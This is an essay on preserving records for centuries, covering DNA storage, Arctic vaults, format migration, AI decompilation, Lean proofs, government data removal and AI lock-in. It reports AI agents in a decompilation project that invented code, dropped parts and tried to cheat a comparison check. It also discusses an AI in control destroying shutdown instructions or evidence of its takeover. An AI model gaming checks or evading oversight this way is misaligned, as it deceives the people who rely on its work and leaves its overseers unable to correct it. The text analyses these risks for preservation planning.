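DNA can hold far more data than glass in the same volume. Software translates a file into the four chemical letters of DNA, at up to two bits per letter, and a machine builds the sequence as thousands of short strands. To read the file, a laboratory sequences the strands and the software puts them back in order. Some strands are lost and others contain wrong, extra or missing letters, so the encoding has to include redundant information.

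In *Comparison of state-of-the-art error-correction coding*, Gimpel, Remschak and colleagues (2026) tested six DNA encoding programs under the same conditions. They ordered strands from two manufacturers that use different methods. The more accurate workflow had about one wrong letter in 1,000, and the other had about 15. If errors fall at random, roughly 12% of the 126-letter strands would contain a mistake in the first case and 85% in the second. The best programs still recovered every file, at densities of 43 exabytes (43 million terabytes) per gram in the first case and 13 in the second.

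Density depends mostly on how few copies of each strand the reader can manage with. *DNA-MGC+* (2026) uses the approximation

density ≈ (bits per letter ÷ copies of each strand) × 113.7 exabytes per gram.

At one bit per letter and two copies, DNA should store 57 exabytes per gram. Gimpel and colleagues measured exactly that density, not counting the extra letters at the ends of each strand that laboratories need for copying. Including those letters lowers the density to 43 exabytes per gram.

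The files in this experiment were 5 to 19 kilobytes, so the largest was about six pages of text. Synthesis cost $14 a kilobyte with the accurate method and $7.90 with the other. At those prices, a 300-page book would cost $7,000 to $13,000, and a terabyte would cost billions. A single copy on microfilm costs about a thousandth as much per page.

There is fairly good evidence that DNA lasts a long time if it stays dry. In 2015, Robert Grass (who also worked on the 2026 comparison) and his colleagues sealed DNA in silica, kept it at 70 °C for a week and recovered the data without errors. By the Arrhenius equation, that is equivalent to about 2,000 years in a central European climate. Biologists have also sequenced natural DNA more than a million years old, though only in very short fragments from cold places.

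Some institutions already use DNA to store small, symbolic collections. On July 4, 2026, a time capsule containing a metal vial of DNA from the Library of Congress was buried in Philadelphia, to be opened in 2276. According to Zongker and Fiscella's *America’s Time Capsule … for 2276*, the DNA encodes Jefferson's rough draft of the Declaration of Independence and 1890 recordings in Passamaquoddy, among other items, and comes with a chip of decoding instructions. Temple University (2026) reports that independent researchers recovered the whole text of the Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, from DNA that Temple scholars had encoded. A test like that is more useful to a funder than another aging study, because it shows that someone other than the maker can read the medium.

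### What is in the vaults

The Arctic World Archive is a shipping container in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the high Arctic. Piql started it in 2017 with the state-owned mining company, and it became an independent foundation in 2025, according to Arctic World Archive's *Preserve your legacy…*. By then customers in more than 30 countries had made over 100 deposits. BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works* lists manuscripts from the Vatican Library, 3D scans of the Taj Mahal and recordings of endangered languages among its holdings. Arctic World Archive's *Largest deposit on Svalbard* reports that the largest deposit so far, on February 28, 2026, came from more than 25 organizations, including UNESCO, but doesn't give its size in terabytes.

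GitHub, the main website where programmers share code, has published much more detail about its part of the vault. On July 8, 2020, Piql placed 186 reels there holding 21 terabytes of software, or about 113 gigabytes a reel. Eleven borosilicate plates would hold all 21 terabytes. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, the snapshot was taken on February 2, 2020, and covers public projects that were recently active or had at least 250 stars, the site's version of a "like". It has only the latest version of each project, without its history of changes, and leaves out most program files over 100 kilobytes that were not source code.

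In September 2022 GitHub added a 1,400-kilogram steel vault and a collection it calls the Tech Tree (*If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*, 2022). The Tech Tree is mostly human-readable pages about computers and the technologies behind them, along with the text of Wikipedia in five languages. The vault now has 188 reels. Both deposits predate ChatGPT, so they are also good snapshots of mostly human-made work.

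Rune Bjerkestrand, who founded the archive, told the BBC that the site is "far away from wars, crisis, terrorism, disasters." A treaty has barred military use of Svalbard since the 1920s, but German warships shelled Longyearbyen, the nearest town, in 1943 and set one of its coal mines on fire. In 2016 meltwater ran into the entrance tunnel of the nearby Global Seed Vault but did not reach the seeds. GitHub expects warming to affect only the outer few meters of permafrost.

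In *Characterization of the chemical, biological and radiological environment*, Skogan, Bøifot and colleagues (2022) found smaller problems inside: fungus growing on the container's plywood floor, and six times as much ammonia in the air as at monitoring stations on the Norwegian mainland. Radiation was low, and there were few microbes in the air. The researchers suggested replacing the plywood with something like steel. This is an easy repair, but it has to be made while people still visit, which they now do three times a year.

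Memory of Mankind, in a salt mine at Hallstatt in Austria, stores records on fired clay tiles. Martin Kunze, a ceramics specialist, founded it in 2012, and it had several hundred tiles by the early 2020s. Some have ordinary text and color pictures, and others have tiny print for reading with a lens. Salt creeps under pressure, so the rock should slowly close around the tiles and seal them in. The mine also has a glass crystal from the University of Southampton that stores a human genome and needs far more equipment to read than the tiles.

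Kunze also works for Cerabyte, a company that writes data in a thin ceramic layer on glass. Its prototypes hold gigabytes, according to TechRadar's *Own a piece of storage history*. Kunze (2026) planned to have a feature film read back for an October 2026 conference, using an industrial microscope and an improvised decoder from CERN.

### Splitting a budget

The densest storage media need advanced machines to read, and media that a person can read with a lens hold very little. A 100-gigabyte M-Disc costs $20. A $100 reel of microfilm holds 2,500 pages, or about 7.5 megabytes of text, so text on film costs nearly 70,000 times as much per byte as data on disc.

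How much to spend on film depends on who the later readers are likely to be. Let P be the chance that they have working drives and computers, and let w be how many times more a collection matters to readers who have none. Assume that readers with machines use only the discs, that the others can use only the film, and that each doubling of a collection adds the same value. The best share of the budget for film is then

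(1 − P) × w ÷ [P + (1 − P) × w].

If P is 90% and both kinds of reader matter equally, film should get 10% of the money. If a collection matters five times as much to readers without machines, perhaps because they have lost everything else, film's share rises to 36%.

| Share spent on film | Discs at each site | Microfilm at each site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 TB | None |
| 10% | 90 TB | 50,000 pages, or about 170 books |
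| 36% | 64 TB | 178,000 pages, or about 590 books |
| All | None | 500,000 pages, or about 1,700 books |

Raising film's share from 10% to 36% shrinks the disc collection by less than a third and more than triples the film library. A foundation that is unsure about P should therefore lean toward film, because the 26 terabytes it would drop from disc are probably the least useful. It should also use some of the film for the instructions that explain the discs.

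These prices leave out labor. Writing the discs for the 36% plan would take about 3,000 hours of drive time, or nearly two weeks with ten drives running day and night. Someone should read every disc back before sealing the boxes, since nobody will be there to replace a bad one.

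## Keeping records readable and understood

Someone who opens those boxes in a century may find every disc intact but be unable to read or understand any of them. To use a digital record, a reader needs a machine that can read the medium, knowledge of the file format, software that still runs, the language of the record, and enough background to make sense of the contents. For a spreadsheet on an M-Disc, that means a Blu-ray drive, a description of the spreadsheet format, a working program that can open it, English, and the knowledge that a column headed "Q3 subs" lists subscription income from July to September.

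A reader needs all five links. If each has a 90% chance of lasting a century, independently of the others, the chance that all five will last is only 59%. Some links break within a single career. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram mentions in *Showing Off to the Universe* that engineers who fired Voyager 1's backup thrusters after 37 years first had to decipher machine code for a custom processor that had long been out of use.

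### One spreadsheet, opened two ways

Suppose an orchestra gives an archive its 1988 budget, made in Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet program of the time. The archive can convert the file to a newer format or run Lotus in an emulator.

The simplest migration is to a plain text table of the values. Almost any program can open one, but it loses the formulas, so a later reader can see that the orchestra expected a loss but not how the treasurer calculated it. Migrating to Excel keeps the formulas, but the two programs calculate some of them differently. If cell A1 contains 3, the formula −A1^2 gives −9 in Lotus and 9 in Excel, because Lotus squares the number first and Excel applies the minus sign first. A converter that copied the formula unchanged would turn a loss into a profit. The treasurer's macros, small programs written in Lotus's own commands, may not work at all.

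An emulator leaves the file unchanged, so −9 stays −9. But readers have to learn that the slash key opens the menu, and they can't easily move the numbers into a modern program to compare them with another orchestra's. Some early copies of Lotus also would not start without the original floppy disk in the drive.

These files are tiny, so the archive should keep the original, the plain table, and pictures of the budget as it looked in Lotus. If one version shows a profit and another shows a loss, a reader will at least know that something went wrong.

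### Rebuilding programs from the finished product

AI models can already write converters for many old formats, and in 2026 they managed the hardest version of the problem, which is decompiling software. Companies usually sell a program as machine code, which a compiler produces from the source code that programmers wrote. When the original source code is lost, archivists decompile the program, working backwards from the machine code to source code that people can read and adapt to new machines.

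Hobbyists had been decompiling video games by hand for years, usually in small teams. On October 15, 2026, their site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community around the work, as Koebler reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). The site's administrator said that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years to decompile.

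TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* gives two reasons for the sudden progress besides better models and tools. Volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of these games, so AI often only had to finish the job. An AI agent can also check its work by compiling its rebuilt code with the original compiler and comparing the result with the published game, byte for byte, as many times as it needs to.

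One project started without that check. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes using AI agents to decompile a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009, in *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. After a month the agents had covered about 80% of the game, and it started up, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very easy to read, but it was wrong because the agents had invented some of the logic and left out parts they judged unnecessary. A separate AI reviewer missed these errors because it accepted the explanations in the other agents' comments.

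Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original. The agents at first tried to cheat it, according to Tom's Hardware, but after three months 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched exactly. Heumann said the work cost about €1,200 with subscriptions and would have cost at least $200,000 without them.

Even a perfect match doesn't recover the source code that the company lost. Compilers normally throw away the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose, and many different source programs produce the same bytes. The rebuilt code will run, but a historian can't learn from it why a programmer did something a certain way. The test also needs the original compiler, so archives should collect compilers along with the programs.

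An archive could have an AI model write two converters for a document format, one into the new format and one back. If a file converted both ways is identical to the original, the new version has kept all the information, though some of it may still display incorrectly. This test can't be used to check a reconstruction of a page destroyed by fire, because there is no original to compare it with.

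### Guesses that look like readings

AI can help historians restore missing text in ancient inscriptions. In 2022 Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschild and colleagues published Ithaca, an AI model trained on Greek inscriptions. They tested it by hiding up to ten letters of known text. Ithaca's first suggestion was right 62% of the time. Historians were right 25% of the time on their own and 72% of the time when they could see Ithaca's suggestions. A later model for Latin, Aeneas, had the right answer among its top 20 suggestions for 73% of gaps of up to ten letters.

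These results are impressive, but an inscription usually has several gaps. If each of five restorations independently has a 62% chance of being right, the whole text has a 9% chance. Ithaca also does best where the missing words are conventional, because it works from other inscriptions. If a city had passed an unusual decree, historians would most want to recover the unusual part, but the model would tend to fill the gap with the usual wording.

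Unlike Ithaca, the software that found text in the carbonized Herculaneum scrolls revealed letters that were already in an X-ray scan. The team that won the main prize in early 2024 trained models to detect ink in small patches of the scan and recovered about 2,000 Greek letters, or 5% of one scroll. The models had no training in Greek, so they couldn't fill in a likely word. The letters Ithaca predicts are gone from the stone, and nobody can recover them unless another copy exists.

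Both kinds of result look the same once someone has typed them out. Editors of inscriptions have solved this problem since the 1930s by putting restored letters in square brackets. Archives should likewise mark AI restorations of any kind, including sharpened photographs and cleaned-up recordings, and store the model's name and its other likely suggestions. Otherwise a guess may enter the training data of the next model, which will then assign it a higher probability.

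### What a language model retains

A copy of a language model would be a poor substitute for a library because it can probably store only a small fraction of its training text word for word. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models whose training it has described in detail, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers (also called weights) adjusted during training. Jack Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models of this type can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter, which comes to 182 gigabytes for this model. Good compression shrinks text to about a tenth of its size, so even if the model used all that capacity to store text word for word, it could hold only about 3% of what it was trained on.

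That 3% would not be a fair sample, because it would favor famous books that many libraries already hold. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model short passages from books and measured the chance that it would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. The chance was better than even for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel.

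For rarer facts, a model often gives a plausible but wrong answer instead. Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, explained part of the reason in 2025. They proved, under certain assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only basic training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Developers can prevent such errors by training models to admit ignorance more often, but this doesn't supply the missing date.

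Weights also have no provenance, so a reader can't find out which document a statement came from, or whether it came from any document. A model is much better used as an index to the records than as a substitute for them. A reader who half remembers a 1970s pamphlet about mending wells with bicycle parts can describe it, and the model can suggest titles and search terms or look through the catalog. The reader then opens the scan. If the model has invented the title, the search fails, which wastes time but adds nothing false to the collection.

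Some researchers have trained models only on old texts. A team led from the University of Zurich described one family of such models, Ranke-4B, in late 2025. Its earliest version uses text only up to 1913, so its answers can't draw on hindsight about the First World War. A historian might use it to explore what educated people took for granted, but would still have to check any claim against dated newspapers and letters. People who wrote little or nothing in 1913 are also missing from the model.

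### Keeping a proof checkable

AI-made science presents archives with records that were never easy to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.)

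The proof will remain correct forever, but people will be able to check it only if they keep several other things.

| What to keep | Why | For this proof |
|---|---|---|
| The proof, with hashes | Source code is easier to study, and an exported version is easier to check | 175,187 files, and an export of 61.6 GB |
| The statement and its definitions | A checker can't tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means | Mathlib, version 4.33.1 |
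| Several independent checkers | One checker may have a bug | Lean's own and at least three others |
| A description of the machine and of Lean's logic | A later reader may have to emulate the computer or write a new checker | About 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space |
| Explanations for people | A checker shows that the theorem is true, not why | Guides, talks and simpler versions |

Exact software versions matter sooner than one might expect. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker supplied with Lean 4.36.0 couldn't read the core library of version 4.33, which the proof uses. Two other checkers in the same release didn't support one construction in the proof, though a newer build of one of them accepted it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, from an anonymous website, reports that the newest Lean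 release broke two of its 26 proof files, a tiny sample that fits the same pattern. An archive should therefore store a complete working system with the proofs, because later versions of Lean may not read them.

An archive should store more than one proof checker because AI models have become good at finding bugs in them. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let a false proof through, and advises extra tests for AI-written code. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that, in response, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche under close human supervision and proved that its method is consistent if ordinary set theory is. A second version in another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs the first.

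Con-leche's own proof was checked with Lean's official checker, so the two are not fully independent. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 Lean checkers written by many people, which is reassuring. An archive could keep five or six of them cheaply.

On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a short version of the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, about 76,000 lines long, and a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six checkers in one test accepted the short version. At 1,000 lines a day, a person would need 47 years to read the original and 11 weeks to read the short version. The original is still worth keeping as evidence of how the proof was found.

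Archives should not assume that an AI-made proof matches its written version. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which argues that the Lean proof for a famous problem about fluid flow did not match the written argument published with it. A correct Lean proof can therefore be published with a faulty explanation.

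### Keeping a proof understood

Alpöge released no readable paper on the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, and Alpöge promised to "do my best to understand and impart understanding of this argument". Others began trying to explain it within days. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to the main case, but the draft relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in 14 parts and links each step to the Lean code. These drafts may disappear from personal web pages in a few years, so an archive should copy them now.

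Two months before the proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honors in mathematics, warned about this kind of result in a statement titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but regard solving problems as a proxy for understanding. A new idea normally goes through years of talks, discussion and simplification before it reaches a textbook that students can follow. The medallists fear that if mathematicians don't do that for AI's ideas, "the crucial human transmission chain between mathematicians would be lost".

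Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Nguyen argued that it may take many people to interpret an AI's proof, but that this was already true of some human proofs. One of Nguyen's examples is the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose proof runs to thousands of pages.

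That example also supports the medallists' case. By the 2010s, the few people who understood the whole classification were mostly near or past retirement, and some were hurrying to finish a shorter version before their knowledge was lost. The pages were safe in libraries, but as with Collins's lasers, there was a risk that nobody would be left who could use the proof.

An archive can record the seminars where people work through a proof, including the wrong turns and the questions that seem too basic to print, though it can't make anyone study the proof. Converting all existing mathematics into Lean would not replace these recordings. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to the idea of leaving a formalized library as a legacy, but warn that a rushed attempt would probably do lasting damage.

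### Records that teach their own decoding

All of this depends on readers knowing something about our languages and machines. A few archives are designed for readers who know less. The Rosetta Disk has text in eight major languages around its edge. The text starts at a readable size and shrinks as it spirals inward, so a finder can see that magnification will reveal more. Its pages include the same texts in many languages, such as the opening of Genesis, along with word lists and notes on grammar.

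Parallel texts work if the reader knows at least one of the languages, or a relative of one. Jean-François Champollion deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs in 1822 partly by matching royal names with the Greek on the Rosetta Stone. Coptic, a late form of Egyptian, helped with the rest. Scholars can read Etruscan aloud because its alphabet came from Greek, but it has no well-understood relative and no long parallel text, so they understand only part of it.

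A primer can start with arithmetic instead. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, explains how this might work in a message to another civilization. The sender writes a series of sums with an unknown symbol:

2 ? 2 = 4

1 ? 2 = 3

The first line could mean addition, multiplication or raising to a power. The second rules out the last two. More examples introduce symbols for subtraction, comparison and "if this is true, do that", which are enough for a small programming language. CosmicOS, by Paul Fitzpatrick, builds one from four basic symbols. The message can then include a program that unpacks its compressed files. Well-compressed data looks random without that program, so the primer has to be uncompressed.

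The same idea can save human programmers a great deal of work. In 2015 Long Tien Nguyen and Alan Kay designed an imaginary computer so simple that its description fits on one page. A programmer should be able to write an imitation of it in an afternoon and then use it to run Smalltalk-72, an influential system from the 1970s. An archive that stored its old software in this form would need to describe only one simple machine instead of dozens of complicated ones.

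Wolfram doubts that any primer can convey meaning to a reader who shares none of our culture. Arithmetic examples show which rules the sender used, but not why anyone cared about them. The plaque on the Pioneer 10 spacecraft includes a drawing of a hydrogen atom. Its designers expected any physicist to recognize the drawing, but Wolfram points out that it depends on conventions from human textbooks. The arrow showing the craft's path may also make sense only to a species that has shot arrows.

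These objections are strong for alien readers but much weaker for human ones, who will still have hands, eyes, hunger and parents. A labeled picture of a child drinking water will probably still make sense to them. Wolfram accepts that pictures have remained fairly understandable throughout history, probably because human eyesight has stayed the same. But specialized diagrams can become unclear much sooner, and the people who draw them are poor judges of their clarity. An archive can easily test its primer by giving it, without the answers, to a few teenagers who have never seen it and watching where they get stuck.

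## Protecting the record from those who would control or rewrite it

Even a record that readers fully understand can give them a false picture of the past if someone has changed it or chosen which parts to show. A government, company or AI system in charge of a collection can delete a few items, edit others without telling anyone, limit who may see them, or offer an AI assistant that people consult instead of reading the sources. Unannounced edits can be harder to detect than deletions, which leave a gap that people may notice. In 2023, some people who owned Roald Dahl's children's books as ebooks found that the text on their devices had changed to a new edition with hundreds of revisions. The publisher defended the changes openly, but the same method would work for someone who wanted to hide them.

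### What US agencies removed in 2025

In early 2025, after President Trump took office, US federal agencies took down or changed about 8,000 web pages and 3,000 data sets, according to tallies in Talking Points Memo's *A Shortlist of Federal Data the Trump Administration Has Tampered With* (2025). Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* (2026) traces the data set figure to a counter on Data.gov, the government's data catalog. That makes the figure less reliable, because the counter also changes when agencies reorganize their sites, which they do often. It rose by 6,000 one month and fell by 2,000 the next. When the article's team counted only data collections that agencies had ended for good, they found dozens.

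The statistician Christopher Marcum estimates in a report that agencies removed 3,000 to 4,000 data sets from public access. The Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions* explains that agencies often left the data online but took down the tools people used to explore it, such as EJScreen, which mapped pollution by neighborhood. Most of the removals were probably legal.

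Unannounced edits are harder to count. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, describe a veterans' health care data set in which someone changed a column title from "gender" to "sex" on March 5, 2025. Eight weeks later, the public change log was still empty. The two researchers compared 232 data sets with archived copies. According to an extract in *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), they found substantial changes in 114, including 106 where "gender" had been changed to "sex". Only 15 carried any notice of the change.

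The researchers checked wording rather than numbers, according to *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (The Journalist's Resource, 2025). The study therefore does not show that anyone falsified a figure. In a quarter of the altered data sets, the new word made the description more consistent. But if a survey asked people about their gender and the column now says "sex", a later researcher will misread the answers. The researchers could detect these edits only where the Internet Archive had an earlier copy.

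Rescuers had started copying data before the change of government. Harvard's law library copied 311,000 data sets from Data.gov between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Library Innovation Lab's *Public Data Project*. *Championing Public Data* (Kellam, 2026) reports that the Data Rescue Project, which began in February 2025, had more than 900 volunteers and had preserved over 2,500 data sets by June 2026. Those were data sets at risk, so subtracting them from the 3,000 doesn't show how many are missing. A court order also restored much of what agencies had removed (Euronews, 2025).

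One clear success is the rescue of a set of infrastructure maps used in disaster planning. The Department of Homeland Security ended public access to them, but *SciopStories for WDPD2026* (Henrik, 2026) lists a copy that anyone can download. *Preserving At-Risk US Federal Data at the University of Cambridge* (Cook, 2026) describes how volunteers there found that some data sets on their list had already disappeared, so they searched web archives and other repositories for copies.

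Rescuers cannot copy data that an agency has stopped collecting. The Department of Agriculture ended its report on household food security, and the national survey of crime victims no longer asks about gender identity. The rescue also had advantages that people under a harsher government would lack. Federal data are generally not under copyright, the courts were functioning, and volunteers could publish what they saved without fear of arrest.

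### Hong Kong

Hong Kong has lost some of those advantages. After a national security law took effect in June 2020, its public libraries began withdrawing political books. In 2023 the newspaper Ming Pao found that about 40% of the political books and recordings it had checked were gone from the libraries. The city's leader, John Lee, replied that people could still buy such books in private shops.

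Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, began deleting programs more than a year old from its online channels in May 2021. A month later the newspaper Apple Daily closed after police froze its accounts, and its website went offline. Volunteers saved many of the programs and thousands of the articles, some of them on a blockchain that no single government can edit.

Those copies survive abroad, but they don't necessarily restore access in Hong Kong, where a resident may take a risk by using them. In 2023 a court there jailed a man for importing picture books about sheep that the authorities considered seditious.

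### When an assistant answers instead

An AI assistant can hide part of the record without altering any file, so comparing file hashes would not reveal the change. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a sentence in its hidden instructions directing it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. That sentence changed Grok's answers to a whole class of questions, though the articles themselves stayed online. xAI blamed an employee and removed it.

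Developers can also build the slant into the model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, its chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Such a refusal is easier to notice than a fluent answer that leaves out an event. In June 2025, Musk announced a plan for Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then to train a new model on the result. He was referring to xAI's training data, not to library collections, but people who relied on Grok alone would see only the rewritten version.

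Many people already read AI answers without opening the sources. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a source inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of questions that trigger a summary.

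An archive can compare two versions of a web page, but an AI assistant may give every user a different answer and keep no public copy. Watchdogs could ask the main assistants a fixed set of questions from several accounts, save the dated answers, and check them against the sources. Asking five assistants a thousand questions each per week would produce 260,000 answers a year. At a cent each, the answers would cost $2,600, though paying people to judge them would cost far more. Libraries should also keep an ordinary search tool for their collections, so that readers can find a document without asking a model whether it exists.

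### The argument that AI could make control permanent

In all of these cases, someone could still correct the record later. *AGI and Lock-in* is the most detailed argument that advanced AI could make this impossible. Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their claims are about what such AI would make possible, not how likely anyone is to use it that way.

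A constitution or scripture records only a little of what its writers thought, so nobody can find out from the Bible what its writers would have thought about a new technology. A regime with advanced AI could instead store whole minds, either copies of human brains or AI systems that had studied its founders' wishes in detail. Error correction and distant copies would protect this information from everything except a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action.

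This is the strongest premise, because people already know how to store data accurately. But a perfect copy preserves the original's mistakes and ambiguities. A rule's effect can also change even if every bit stays the same, because the meanings of the terms it depends on, such as "citizen" or "death", may change.

The regime therefore has to apply its values to new cases without changing those values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, so that it carries nothing over from earlier ones. Several copies could process the evidence in different orders and then vote. Other AI systems would do the daily work, with frequent tests and resets to an earlier state.

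The authors are less confident here, and admit they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. Voting among copies of an AI system removes random errors, but the copies share the same weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. The regime also needs AI that reliably does what its founders want, which nobody yet knows how to build. The authors reply that a dominant regime could settle for human-level AI and take its time making it safe. That helps only after the regime has won, because a group still racing for power might have to rely on faster, less reliable systems, and lose control to them.

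Rulers have fallen to foreign armies, coups by their own guards, and disputes over succession. A world government staffed by loyal AI would have no foreign enemies or human guards, and it need not face a succession because its systems could run indefinitely. It could also watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival power.

This step assumes that a would-be world ruler has already achieved dominance. Rival states with their own AI may never let one group get that far, though the paper suggests that states might agree to build a joint system to enforce a compromise. Ending aging may also matter less than it seems. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in the paper, found that dictators who did not age would stay in power only about four years longer on average.

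The authors think that a society could, more likely than not, stay stable for a trillion years if it never met aliens, but they claim only that their arguments justify giving this possibility at least a 20% probability. The arguments show how old causes of instability might disappear more convincingly than they rule out new ones. Even a much shorter period of stability would matter for an archive, because a regime that lasted 200 years could outlast most untended disks and everyone who remembered what came before.

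### Archive methods in a regime's hands

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a regime that would protect its values with the same error-correction methods that a good archive uses for its files. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, thinks these methods would make such a regime more stable than North Korea's, where each new leader brought some change. The group suggests weakening the regime's AI with deliberate errors or forced restarts. Someone would have to build these into the AI before the regime took power, because a regime in power would treat them as sabotage.

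Some archive tools could help a censor. Police could use hashes to scan a million computers for exact copies of a banned file. If a regime controlled four-fifths of the computers in a LOCKSS network like the one described earlier, the remaining libraries would automatically replace their good copies with the regime's version. The libraries can prevent this by refusing any repair that does not match a hash published when the file first arrived.

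A regime afraid of drift would also have a reason to restrict access to much of the human record. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could shield its AI systems from any argument or fact that would make them doubt their purpose, and stop everyone else from exploring such ideas. Works of political philosophy and histories of failed empires would be obvious targets.

### What a dispersed record could do

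Widely held copies of the record could show people that others had lived differently. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. If no free society were left, old films and letters might supply some of the same evidence, though a ruler could dismiss a past society more easily than an existing one nearby.

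Records can also help hold people to account. In 2005, investigators in Guatemala found about 80 million pages of police files in a neglected building. In 2010, prosecutors used some of them to convict two former policemen over the 1984 disappearance of a student. Officials have reason to fear such records only if they expect to lose power one day.

For later correction, a copy has to outlast the regime. Let f be the chance that the regime falls in any year, and q the chance that a hidden copy disappears. The chance that the regime goes first is roughly

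f ÷ (f + q).

The table compares a regime that lasts 50 years on average (f = 2%) with one that lasts 10,000 years (f = 0.01%). It assumes that copies fail independently and that nobody replaces them.

| Hidden copies | Chance that at least one outlasts a 50-year regime | Chance for a 10,000-year regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, 1% yearly loss | 67% | 1% |
| 10 copies, 1% yearly loss | 98% | 3% |
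| 1 copy, 0.1% yearly loss | 95% | 9% |
| 10 copies, 0.1% yearly loss | Almost 100% | 25% |

Ten ordinary copies protect well against a typical dictatorship but add little protection against a regime that lasts 10,000 years. Durable media help more against such a regime. These estimates are optimistic, because a regime that searches for copies can destroy many at once.

A surviving copy is no use to people who aren't allowed to read it or can't act on what they read. If AI let rulers govern without their subjects' cooperation, the whole population could believe a history book and still be unable to change anything. A dispersed record is therefore most useful before control is complete. There may be time to use it, since Finnveden and colleagues expect that a regime could start out stable enough to last a few decades and then gradually increase its stability.

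### Would an AI in control keep the record?

If AI systems displaced people altogether, the record's survival might depend on whether those systems had a reason to keep it. Any answer is speculative. The main texts on the question are letters people wrote to persuade a future AI, so they are evidence of which arguments exist, but not of how an AI would behave.

An AI has reason to keep the record because storing it would take almost no resources. Turchin (2021) estimates in *Message to Any Future AI* that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could store exabytes of information about humanity. The estimate is not outlandish, since DNA at the density Gimpel and colleagues measured would need about 23 milligrams per exabyte. Turchin adds that an AI might later want the information to model how civilizations produce AI, to predict what alien AIs are like, or to trade with them. The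 AI could still delete the data later, but it may never recover unique data once they are deleted.

*Epistle to the Successor*, which Chakrabarti (2025) adapted from an earlier letter by James Miller and others, also appeals to the value of keeping options open. It points out that humans are a real example of an advanced species that evolved, which could help an AI understand any others it met. The letter asks the AI to spare living people and the biosphere, because restoring them later might take more resources than leaving them alone.

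The argument that preservation takes few resources works much better for data than for people. Data need milligrams of material, whereas Turchin's plan for housing all of humanity in space needs about 100 billion tons. An AI that accepted the argument might keep humanity's records but get rid of the people. Turchin comes close to conceding this by asking an AI that must kill people to scan their brains first.

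An AI might also not keep the record even if doing so took few resources. Once it has learned what it needs, the information may no longer be useful to it, and a summary might seem good enough. It could also have reasons to destroy some records, such as instructions for shutting it down or evidence of how it took power. Turchin's personal guess is that such a message has around a 1% chance of making a dangerous AI safer, but this is not an estimate of whether the AI would keep the record.

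An AI that expected to exist for a long time would probably keep some of the record, because almost any chance of using it later would justify the few milligrams of storage material. But it might never let people read what it kept, in which case the record would survive out of people's reach, like books in a locked Hong Kong storeroom. Archives should not skip any preservation work just because an AI might do it.

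### Protective measures and what they cost

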